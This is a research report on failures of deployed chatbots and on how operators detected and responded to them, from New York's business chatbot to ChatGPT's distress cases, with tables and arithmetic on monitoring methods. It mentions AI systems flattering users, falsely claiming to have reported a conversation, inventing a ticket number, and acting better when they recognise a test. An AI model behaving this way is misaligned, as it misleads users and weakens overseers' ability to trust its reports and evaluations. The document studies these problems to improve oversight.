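The audit came out on 30 December 2025, two days before a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office. A member of his transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. At a press conference on the city's $12 billion budget gap, Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, in The Markup, reports that it was gone by 4 February 2026 and that a notice on its web page said the "beta test has ended".

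Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of $12 billion, and Mamdani conceded that it would not close the gap. He was using the chatbot as an example of careless spending, and it was a good one because few people used it. If the 1,100 questions a month of summer 2025 were typical, the chatbot answered about 31,000 in its 28 months, at roughly $16 each. The true figure could be quite different, since public use may have been heavier in 2024 and the chatbot's running cost is unclear. Building its foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

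The chatbot's cost gave the new administration a reason to shut it down, but the journalists' work had brought it to the administration's attention. Without a change of mayor, the chatbot might well have stayed online, since the technology office had told the auditors that it had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing. On 20 October 2026, the city's consumer department proposed customer service rules for businesses that would cover their automated systems, according to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026).

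### Disclaimers

New York's first visible response to the investigation was to rewrite the warning on the chatbot's page, which had said that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". In the new warning, the city called the chatbot a beta product, told users to check its answers through the links provided, and warned them not to treat those answers as legal or professional advice. The city later made visitors accept the chatbot's limitations before they could use it.

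The city had changed the warning text around the chat without making the chatbot's answers agree with it. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. A line in the system prompt might have corrected that reply, but the city would still have been telling businesses not to take advice from a chatbot it had built to advise them.

A disclaimer also leaves users with the work that the chatbot was supposed to save them. Users who check every answer against the linked page are in effect using a search engine, and those who don't check are no safer than before. The warning never reaches the people who may suffer most from a wrong answer, such as a waiter who loses his tips or a tenant whom a landlord turns away.

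It is uncertain how much legal protection a disclaimer gives. In Moffatt, Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule, and Rivers still did not expect the customer to check it. A prominent warning next to the answer might have made relying on it less reasonable. But Rivers also asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to be accurate, and a company that knows about a specific error would struggle to meet that standard with a general warning.

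Disclaimers are still useful for undiscovered faults, especially when they name the chatbot's weak subjects and link to a page or person that can settle the question. But they are a poor response to a known fault. The city could have blocked the topic of tips within hours of The Markup publishing the chatbot's wrong answer.

### Why some faults lasted hours and others months

Cursor's bot gave customers false information about their subscriptions, much as Air Canada's chatbot misinformed Moffatt about fares, and a Cursor founder corrected the error the same day. The DPD and New York cases, by contrast, are consistent with organizations reacting to embarrassment and ignoring bad advice.

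The errors affected each organization's finances differently. Cursor was publicly losing subscribers and could lose more with every hour of delay. Air Canada's error brought in money, because passengers who believed the chatbot bought full-price tickets and the airline then kept the difference. There is no evidence that the airline left the error in place for that reason, but it had little financial reason to fix it quickly. New York's errors cost the city nothing directly.

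Some errors were also easier to confirm than others. Anyone can see from a screenshot that a chatbot has sworn, and Truell knew his own company's login policy. A reader had to know or look up employment, housing and consumer law to recognise New York's mistakes. This difficulty explains only the five months before The Markup's article, because afterwards the city had a list of wrong answers and its own lawyers to check them.

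Moffatt's complaint was also private. It reached an employee who could apologise but apparently could not order a refund or get the chatbot corrected. Other passengers may have received the same answer, had their claims refused and given up, particularly if they had not kept a screenshot. Beauchamp and the Cursor user posted publicly, so their complaints reached the whole company at once, along with thousands of strangers.

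In New York, the main obstacle to removing the chatbot was probably political. Adams had presented it as a symbol of a modern city government, so removing it would have meant admitting a failure, while promising to improve it did him little political harm. His successor could remove it and blame him for the expense.

### Woolworths and other cases from 2026

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths had both kinds of fault in one chatbot. In early 2026 customers reported that its assistant, Olive, had started talking about its "mother". The information systems researcher Uri Gal explains in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that the remarks seem to have come from scripts several years old. When a customer typed something that looked like a date of birth, the software probably responded with a matching "fun fact". Woolworths removed the script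 after customers complained.

Further tests showed that Olive also got the prices of basic groceries wrong. When Gal asked for the price of one product, it told him whether the item was in stock and explained the pickup fees. He suggests that the language model was not connected closely enough to current prices. A wrong price can hurt a household on a tight budget more than a strange remark about a mother, yet Woolworths is reported to have fixed only the script. Olive's opening message warns that it may make mistakes, and Gal finds this hard to reconcile with the company's promotion of it as a trusted source.

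This fits the pattern of DPD and New York, though not conclusively. Deleting an old script is much simpler than reliably connecting a model to thousands of changing prices, so Woolworths may have started on both fixes and finished the easier one first. The public dates are also too vague to calculate a response time for either.

In a second case from 2026, by contrast, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap took its AI support agent offline after the agent gave a customer false information, then found and corrected the cause, according to CX Foundation (2026). Like Cursor, the company treated false information as a reason to act. It was still considering what part AI should play in its customer service. CX Foundation also reports that in April 2026 Facebook's support agent gave a customer an invented ticket number, which resembles ChatGPT's false assurance to Allan Brooks that it had reported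 his conversation.

Most withdrawals probably never make the news. Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers and suggests that a typical support chatbot has probably gone offline and restarted at some point. The figure calls for caution, since an hour's pause for maintenance is very different from a withdrawal after harmful advice. But if it is even roughly right, many companies switch off faulty chatbots without a viral post or a lawsuit, and the famous cases make operators look slower than they usually are.

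## Who found the harms, and how long it took

Outsiders gave the first known warning in eleven of the twelve best-documented cases. The table lists the cases by the date of that warning. "By" before a date means someone may have told the operator earlier.

| Case | Fault began | First warning | First public report | Containment | Final outcome | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | Unknown | 2017, by Watkins's account | 2018 | Unknown | Company bankrupt in 2023 | Outside doctor |
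| Woebot and Wysa | Unknown | By December 2018 | December 2018 | Unknown | Woebot updated; Wysa promised an update | Journalist |
| Tessa | 2022, date unknown | October 2022 | 29 May 2023 | 30 May 2023 | Withdrawn | Outside professionals |
| Air Canada | By 11 November 2022 | By 5 February 2023 | 14 February 2024 | Unknown | Tribunal ordered payment | Customer |
| DPD | 17 or 18 January 2024 | 18 January 2024 | 18 January 2024 | By 20 January 2024 | AI part sent for updating | Customer |
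| New York City | September or October 2023 | By 29 March 2024 | 29 March 2024 | Unknown, at latest on removal | Removed by 4 February 2026 | Journalists |
| Character.AI | Unknown | By October 2024 | October 2024 | 25 November 2025 | Settlements, then bankruptcy | Relative, through a lawsuit |
| ChatGPT, distress | Unknown | March 2025 | By August 2025 | August 2025 | GPT-4o retired; lawsuits continue | Users |
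| ChatGPT, flattery | 24 April 2025 | Before release | 24 or 25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Rolled back by 29 April | Own staff |
| Cursor | Unknown | By April 2025 | April 2025 | Three hours after the public post | Bug fixed, AI replies labelled | Customers |
| Google's liver-test summaries | Unknown | By 2 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 | By 11 January 2026 | Two summaries removed | Journalists |
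| ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | By 23 February 2026 | 23 February 2026 | None known | OpenAI says it keeps updating the model | Researchers |

Users or customers found the harm first in four cases, journalists in three, outside professionals in two, researchers in one and a bereaved mother in one. The company's own staff were the first to worry in only one case, the flattering version of ChatGPT. Woolworths and Who Gives A Crap are not included because their public dates are too vague.

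### Detection and response times

Only four of the faults have a reasonably clear starting date, and each of those began with a launch or an update. Detection time is therefore unknown for most of the faults, but response time is easier to work out.

| Case | Detection time | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Unknown | 3 hours from the public post |
| DPD | About a day at most | 2 days at most |
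| ChatGPT, flattery | None, since staff objected before release | 3 to 4 days from the start of the rollout |
| Google | Unknown | Up to 9 days from publication |
| ChatGPT, distress | Unknown | 5 months |
| Tessa | Unknown | 7 to 8 months |
| Character.AI | Unknown | 13 months from the lawsuit |
| New York City | 7 months at most | 22 months at most from publication |
| ChatGPT Health | Less than 8 weeks | No containment known |
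| Air Canada | At least 86 days, if the screenshot was the first warning | Unknown |

Four responses took nine days or less, and the other four probably took five months or more. In all four quick cases, people complained publicly almost from the start of the measured period. Publicity can't fully explain the speed, though, because New York City and Character.AI also faced public criticism and took far longer. The quick times may be underestimates, since earlier private complaints, such as those to Cursor, have no known date.

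An operator can report a shorter response time by counting from a later warning. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), NEDA said the problem with Tessa "came to our attention" on Monday night, 29 May. By that count, it responded in less than a day.

Air Canada may also have received its first warning earlier than the table shows. The Civil Resolution Tribunal records that Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November 2022 and was emailing the airline in December. If the application or one of those emails mentioned the chatbot's answer, Air Canada was warned up to 80 days before the screenshot arrived.

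### Unseen harms and ignored warnings

Operators may have been slow because they could not see the harm, or because they had been told and did not act. The first explanation best fits Google, ChatGPT Health, Woebot, Wysa, DPD and Cursor. There is no public evidence that anyone warned these companies before the outsiders in the table did, though private complaints could easily have gone unrecorded.

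Tessa's case shows how much detection can depend on who is looking. Yahoo Life reported that Tessa's traffic rose by 600% after the news about the helpline. If every visitor had the same small chance of noticing and reporting a bad answer, seven times as many visitors would cut the expected wait for a report to one seventh. The real effect was probably larger, because some of the new visitors were eating disorder professionals checking whether Tessa was safe.

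Operators that run another company's software may also know less about its risks. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to US investors. Companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents involving AI they had supplied, but in 24% of those involving AI they had only deployed. This is indirect evidence, because a company can know about a risk and consider it too small to mention to investors.

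The second explanation fits Air Canada's handling of the refund. An employee had the screenshot and agreed that the answer was misleading, but the airline still refused to pay. Air Canada says it offered a C$200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, and Moffatt says they did not accept it. The airline also told Moffatt that it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but it is unknown whether it did so promptly.

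NEDA passed on Ostroff's screenshots of Tessa in October 2022, and the snack advice soon disappeared. But the screenshots also showed that Tessa could give diet advice, and there is no sign that anyone checked its other answers for the same problem. At OpenAI, managers knew the update felt wrong to the company's testers, but released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

Both journalists and its own staff warned New York City about its chatbot. According to the New York City Comptroller, one of the technology office's reports from summer 2025 analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 about government services and programmes, including one about the current mayor. The office says it fixed some faults, but two years after launch it was still running the chatbot and had no plan to finish testing it. Babylon and Character.AI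 also received detailed complaints long before any full correction, although both made partial changes.

The ChatGPT distress cases fit both explanations. OpenAI could not see how many people were affected, because it was not searching conversations for signs of distress. But its leaders had received the emails of March 2025, and its support staff later received Allan Brooks's account of his case. OpenAI also held the conversations and had helped to develop classifiers that might have found some of the other people affected. So from March onwards, it could not see the harm partly because it had not acted on the warning. Some of the five months went into building a safer model, which takes time even for a company that takes the problem seriously.

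Brooks's message never got from support to safety staff. Such misrouting happens in well-organised companies too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the generative AI incidents that people reported, 14.3% had to move from one team to another. Of the incidents found by automated monitors, 90.7% went to the right team first time.

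### The warnings that came to nothing

The important warning is much easier to pick out after the harm is known. A support team with a hundred complaints cannot tell which one will end up in court, and journalists rarely write about the 99 that don't. If operators had acted on every complaint, they would have delayed useful updates and closed services that people needed.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has not said how often its testers disliked an update that turned out well. If they had objected to all five, and each objection had delayed the release by two weeks, users would have waited a total of ten extra weeks for improvements.

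Only Babylon published figures for both founded and unfounded warnings. By its disputed count, up to four in five of Watkins's concerns were mistaken. Even on those figures, checking them was worthwhile. If each check took two hours (an invented figure), finding each genuine error took at most ten hours, which is very little if the error could mean a missed heart attack. Taking the chatbot offline after every concern would have meant up to 100 shutdowns for the same 20 errors.

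The objection that warnings look clear only in hindsight is therefore a good reason not to act on every warning, but a weak reason not to check them. At Microsoft, 6.6% of the generative AI incidents reported by people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those raised by automated monitors. The people reporting were engineers and cloud customers, and they mostly reported technical failures, so an operator should expect more mistaken complaints from the general public.

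The objection is also weak in Air Canada's case, because an employee confirmed the error at the time. Ostroff's screenshots were also clear, but their connection to the events of May 2023 may have been less close than it looks in hindsight, since Cass says the snack advice had nothing to do with the generative feature. The emails to OpenAI were much harder to judge because their writers were happy.

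### Incidents that never become public

Eleven out of twelve is almost certainly higher than the true share of incidents that outsiders find. A company usually has no reason to publish a fault that its staff catch early, whereas a discovery by a customer or journalist is often already public.

This selection can make a small difference in who finds faults look enormous, and can even reverse which group appears to find more. Suppose staff find 300 incidents and outsiders find 100. If one in 100 of the staff's discoveries and about one in three of the outsiders' become public, the public hears of 3 incidents found by staff and 33 found by outsiders. Outsiders then account for eleven in twelve of the known cases, although staff found three-quarters of all the incidents.

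Microsoft's records suggest that this effect is real. Automated monitors found 61.7% of the generative AI incidents, and people reported the other 38.3%. Those people included Microsoft's own engineers, so outsiders must have reported a smaller share than that. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7% of incidents.

These figures do not give the share for harmful advice. Only 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely involved bad output, which included low-quality answers and faulty content filters. The rest were slow services and failed deployments, which machines can detect more easily. Users often report bad output, according to the paper, so outsiders probably find a larger share of harmful answers than of incidents in general.

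Companies rarely disclose incidents themselves. Of the 1,901 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' study, companies reported 33 (1.7%) in their filings with the US securities regulator. Those filings are written for investors, and the count excludes blog posts and private companies such as OpenAI, so it understates how much companies disclose. But many internal discoveries probably get no more than a short release note, like OpenAI's note about the o4-mini version it withdrew in June 2025 after its monitoring raised an alarm.

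The selection of cases also affects the response times. A dispute that lasts for months produces tribunal decisions, audits and court filings, and those records make a case well documented. The twelve cases show that organisations can receive a specific warning and leave the fault in place for months, but their response times are weak evidence of how long an ordinary repair takes.

### What incident databases can count

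Larger collections could correct for this, but nobody appears to have used one to count who first noticed each harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that includes the Tessa case, and the OECD's incident monitor both rely on news reports. Developers can keep fuller records of their own incidents, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse internal records.

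Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's editors had labelled 163 of the reports as responses to an incident. Only five were official statements the responsible company had volunteered, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay. Most of the others quoted companies answering journalists, or recorded what victims and lawmakers had done.

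The database names the people who submit incidents, but they are usually passing on a news story and did not find the harm themselves. The seven most active submitters submitted more than 70% of the incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). A change in the number of entries can therefore reflect how much time a few volunteers had. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says that some uncertainty about the cause and extent of a harm is unavoidable.

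The OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically. Its entry on DPD, *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), lists damage to the company's reputation as a reason for counting the swearing as a harm. A patient who privately received a wrong dose and told no one would not appear in either database.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to measure this gap for conversations about suicide and self-harm. They searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a US user or failed to discourage them. They then estimated the true number of such conversations from OpenAI's published rates and the number of people using chatbots.

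| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, while the estimated number of bad answers rose by about two-thirds. The estimated share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. Chatbots were probably becoming safer in each conversation but handling many more conversations. Someone who looked only at the entries would conclude that each conversation was becoming more dangerous.

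The estimates are very rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI measured bad answers on deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals are probably too high. Even if they were a hundred times too high, the database would contain only a tiny fraction of the bad answers.

Health regulators have older reporting systems, but these hardly cover software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that 215 of the 5.1 million reports received from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000, concerned products classed as software medical devices. Few such products were in use, so the number alone does not prove under-reporting. However, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions how well MAUDE captures problems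 particular to AI. General-purpose chatbots are even less likely to appear there. As of May 2026, the FDA had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

None of these studies measures how long harms went unnoticed, and the basic dates are often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues used the day the harm began when the records gave one. For 865 of their 1,901 incidents (46%), they had to use the date under which a database listed the case, so detection times for those incidents cannot be calculated from these records.

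## Monitoring that would have found the harms sooner

Customers, journalists and doctors found most of these faults by asking a few ordinary questions, so the operators could have found them too. Monitoring methods differ in cost, in which faults they miss and above all in how many conversations they need. A service with hundreds of millions of users can detect small changes statistically, but a charity's chatbot with a few hundred users a month needs other methods.

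### Reading transcripts

In a transcript review, someone reads a random sample of real conversations. If a share p of all conversations goes wrong, the chance that all n conversations in the sample are fine is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one bad conversation is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. The reading times below assume the pace of Tessa's researchers, about a minute and a half per user.

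| Share of conversations that go wrong | Conversations to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 | 44 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 750 hours |

A reviewer who notices only half of the bad answers has to read about twice as many conversations.

Cass's own count implies that at most about one in 15 users received dieting advice during Tessa's last weekend. Before that, Tessa averaged about 350 users a month. If one in 100 of them received dieting advice, reading every transcript would probably have revealed it within a month of Cass's upgrade. If only one in 1,000 did, reviewers would have needed transcripts from about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of finding a case. Collecting those would have taken more than eight months, and NEDA might have withdrawn the chatbot before any reviewer saw a bad answer.

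New York City could probably have found errors in its chatbot's answers sooner by checking a small sample, but the reviewer would have needed to know the city's employment and housing law to spot them. According to the city technology office's records, between 7% and 15% of the chatbot's answers in August 2025 were inaccurate. If the rate was at least as high at the launch in 2023, 40 random answers would very probably have included a wrong one.

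At ChatGPT's scale, it also matters whether reviewers sample users or messages. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. To be 95% sure of including at least one case, a reviewer would need to sample about 4,300 users or 30,000 messages. A single message may also look harmless without the rest of the conversation. Allan Brooks's conversation was a million words long, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

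### Probe conversations after every change

Staff write the probes about dangers they can foresee and decide in advance what an acceptable answer must contain. They run the whole set after every change to the model, the prompt, the documents or the filters. An operator that may not hear about its vendor's changes should also run the set on a fixed day each week. At two minutes per answer, grading 50 probes takes less than two hours.

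Tessa is the clearest case for probing a live chatbot with test messages. Sharon Maxwell and Alexis Conason both got weight-loss advice from it when they described an eating disorder and asked for help. Any specialist would have put a message like that in the first ten probes. NEDA could have run those probes without having Tessa's transcripts or knowing that Cass had changed the software.

One run of each probe is not enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In Mount Sinai's study of ChatGPT Health, the advice was to wait in 28 of 32 replies to the patient with asthma and in 5 of 32 replies to the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis. If those were the chances of failure on each run, one run would catch the first fault 88% of the time but the second only 16%. A tester would have to run the second case 18 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

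Short tests can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of scenarios that involved longer conversations on these subjects. The two tests used different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole gap.

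Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues automated these longer probes in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). One language model plays a user with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, and one of six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan. It talks to the chatbot for up to ten turns, and another model scores the chatbot's answers. Running all 30 combinations three times takes 90 conversations per chatbot, and the study covered nine chatbots.

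Concerning behaviour became more common as the conversations went on, and it rose fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Ten turns is very short compared with what Brooks went through, so a good result here would not rule out a problem that takes weeks to develop.

These tests depend on a convincing simulated user and a reliable judge. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), another study with simulated users, two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology checked whether the messages showed the intended level of distress. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 27 clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges and judged only 1% clearly artificial. The clinicians' ratings of concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's and at 0.41 with one another's. The judge was therefore about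 as reliable as one clinician. That is a fairly low standard for deciding whether a single answer was safe, but it may be good enough for comparing averages over many answers.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as worrying and harmless. It can scan every conversation on a service, but when the problem is rare, most of its alarms are false.

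Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity). At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, a million users include 700 who show such signs. The classifier flags 630 of them and misses 70. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, or 9,993 people. Only 630 of its 10,623 alarms are right, which is about 6%. Better specificity helps a great deal:

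| Specificity | Correct alarms per million users | False alarms per million users | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

With 800 million weekly users, the first classifier would raise 8.5 million alarms a week. If a person spent two minutes on each, the company would need about 7,000 full-time reviewers.

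A high share of false alarms is acceptable if the response is mild. Anthropic runs a classifier on active conversations in its Claude app, and an alarm brings up a banner with links to crisis support. A user who sees the banner unnecessarily loses very little. Calling the police about the same user could do serious harm, so it would need much stronger evidence.

A company could also run the classifier only on a group in which the problem is more common. If the heaviest 1% of users were ten times as likely as average to show signs of psychosis or mania, 39% of the alarms among them would be right instead of 6%, but that group would contain only a tenth of all the cases. A classifier for eating disorders could work very well from the start on an eating disorder charity's website. If 30% of visitors had an eating disorder (an invented figure), 97% of the alarms from the first classifier in the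 table would be right.

Published accuracy scores can be misleading for the same reason. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise delusion-related language, using 1,500 Reddit posts that were candidates for it and 1,500 that were not. On posts not used in training, 94% of its positive results were right, and it found 88% of the delusion-related posts. These scores imply that it wrongly flagged between 2% and 6% of the other posts. At 0.07% prevalence, only 1% to 3% of its alarms would be right. The study used the classifier to score simulated conversations and did not propose it as an alarm, but an operator who read only the 94% figure might buy a similar classifier for that purpose.

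An alternative is to ask a large language model to judge each conversation as it develops. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this on one-sided emotional attachment. A Claude model judged each of 30 invented dialogues five times after every message. When the system acted only on a unanimous verdict, it stopped all ten dialogues that showed such an attachment and none of the other twenty. With a majority vote, it also stopped six of the ten dialogues in which the chatbot was merely sycophantic.

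The unanimous rule raised no false alarms in twenty dialogues, but that result is statistically consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. Claude also wrote the dialogues, which may have made them easier for another Claude model to recognise. The method processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot, so a large service could probably use it only on conversations already flagged by a classifier that needs less computing power.

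Classifiers would have helped most in the ChatGPT distress cases and at Character.AI, where people revealed the danger in private conversations. They would have helped little at DPD or Air Canada, where running a few probes would have been simpler.

### Canary releases that measure harm

A canary release needs enough users to separate a real change from chance. Suppose the share of users with a worrying conversation is p₁ on the old version and p₂ on the new one. Each group then needs about

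7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

users. The 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its power) and limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. To detect a doubling from 0.15% to 0.30%, each group needs about 15,600 users. To detect a rise from 0.15% to 0.18%, each needs about 287,000, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required and this difference is only a fifth as large.

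ChatGPT can easily supply either number, since 287,000 is less than 0.04% of 800 million. Tessa would have needed more than seven years to supply two groups of 15,600. A canary release of Cass's upgrade would still have exposed fewer people to it, but nobody could have learned much from the comparison.

Detecting common faults takes far fewer people. If OpenAI's April 2025 update had raised the share of flattering answers from 10% to 20% (invented figures), about 200 graded answers from each version would have been enough to show it. OpenAI's A/B test measured approval instead, so a larger trial would only have made the same misleading result more precise.

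The size of a trial does matter when few users have the kind of conversation being tested. With OpenAI's August 2026 model, rule-breaking answers rose from 3.3% to 9.9% in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI's online trials found no increase. To detect a rise of that size, a trial would need about 220 real conversations about self-harm with each version. If 0.15% of users have one in a week, a week-long trial would need about 145,000 users per version. It would need about 1.6 million if the real failure rates were a tenth as high, which is plausible because OpenAI made the simulations difficult on purpose. A trial of 100,000 users could therefore have missed the increase in either case.

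A slower rollout also limits the damage. If OpenAI had held the April 2025 rollout at 5% of users over the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have received the flattering version instead of 500 million, and those users would surely still have complained.

A canary release that lasts a few days is a poor way to detect harm that builds up over weeks. Brooks's delusion lasted three weeks, and in the first few days he would have looked like an enthusiastic customer.

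### Replaying old conversations through a new version

OpenAI tried a method called replay with GPT-5.5. In replay, a new model rewrites the last answer in old conversations, and software grades the results before anyone outside the company sees the new version.

OpenAI has tested how well replay predicts a model's behaviour after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For categories of prohibited content whose real rate had changed by half or more between versions, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7, hardly better than guessing.

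Its forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted that answers encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance would fall slightly, from the previous model's 12.6 per 100,000 to 10.6, but the real rate was 32.1. Across all 20 categories, replay was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the biggest errors to differences between their replay software and the live service, and say they have since corrected the main suspected cause.

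Replay also changes only one answer, so it cannot show how a person would have reacted to a less flattering one. It cannot find failures that are missing from the sample, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Replayed conversations are more realistic than invented probes. When another model judged whether conversations were tests, it recognised at least 98.9% of the traditional tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. Replayed conversations looked almost as natural as live ones. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than with users.

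*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on the kind of conversation that harmed Brooks. It took 589 excerpts, usually about 20 messages long, from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Newer models did better than the original chatbots, though not in every respect. In the original conversations, 86% of the answers scored for delusional behaviour showed it, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4.

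Longer conversations again led to worse answers. When the researchers added another 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, the share of answers that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The exact figures are uncertain because the automated judge agreed with human labels only 78% of the time, but the increase is consistent with OpenAI's admission that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

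The same study shows how replaying old conversations can mislead. GPT-4o had written most of the original answers, yet when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts, the share of delusional answers fell from 86% to 50%. The model had improved little, if at all. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbot had already behaved badly, so a second attempt was bound to look better. A company should therefore rerun both the old and the new version and compare the two sets of fresh answers.

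A small vendor could use replay too. Tessa's researchers had transcripts from 2,409 users. If Cass's new software gave bad advice in one of every 1,000 such conversations, replaying them all before the upgrade would have had a 91% chance of revealing at least one example.

### Complaints and outside experts

A complaint is useful only if it reaches someone who can recognise what it means. Suppose one harmed user in 100 complains and one complaint in ten reaches the safety team. The team then receives about one warning for every 1,000 people harmed. If support staff passed on every complaint about harm, the team would receive one for every 100, even if users complained no more often.

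Companies need a short written rule that any message mentioning injury, self-harm, losing touch with reality, dangerous advice or a false statement of policy goes the same day to a named person who can block a topic. That person should then search for other users with the same problem. The rule would have moved Brooks's report out of the queue for personalisation advice, and Moffatt's screenshot could have led Air Canada to check its other customers' conversations. The rule might not have caught the emails that delighted users sent to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, unless it also covered claims that the chatbot was revealing hidden truths.

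Anthropic says it has internal procedures for when users or third parties, rather than its automatic detection, raise concerns about a user's safety. These include assessing how specific and immediate a suicide risk is. Anthropic has not said how quickly it responds, the detail that would have mattered most to Brooks.

Outside experts need a separate channel for reporting problems, because their reports are more valuable than an average complaint and support staff can rarely judge them. A workable channel would give them a named contact, a reply within a few days, permission to test the product and a list of what the company had changed, so that they could repeat their tests. David Watkins had none of this when he tried to warn Babylon in 2018. Ostroff got a response about Tessa, but nobody asked her to review its other answers.

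Such a channel takes a few hours a week to run and causes some embarrassment. It depends on experts choosing to test the product, usually unpaid, and they see only the chatbot's replies to them. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Replaying those chats correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance but much weaker than what OpenAI can do with its own data.

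### What each case might have gained

The estimates below assume that someone would have acted on the monitoring results. Several operators did not act when outsiders gave them the same information.

| Case | Most promising check | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Weekly probes by eating disorder specialists | Nearly five months at least, counting from the end of 2022 |
| ChatGPT, flattery | Replay of the old and new versions, graded for flattery | The whole incident |
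| ChatGPT, distress | Complaint routing, then classifiers on the heaviest users | Weeks or months, though OpenAI still had to build a safer model |
| Character.AI | Search of public character descriptions; probes of the crisis pop-up | Unknown for the first harm; weeks for the faulty pop-up |
| Babylon | A channel for outside doctors; probes that change only the patient's sex | Up to two years or more |
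| Woebot and Wysa | Probes about abuse, written by child protection staff | Discovery before the BBC's test |
| Google's liver-test summaries | Review by doctors of many wordings and related tests | Unknown, since nobody knows when the fault began |
| ChatGPT Health | Repeated probes of varied emergencies | Up to seven weeks |
| DPD | A few rude probes after the update | One or two days |
| Air Canada | Comparison of the chatbot's answer with the linked page | At least 86 days |
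| Cursor | Reading support replies after the login change | Probably hours or days |
| New York City | A lawyer's review of about 40 answers | Five or six months before the journalists' report |

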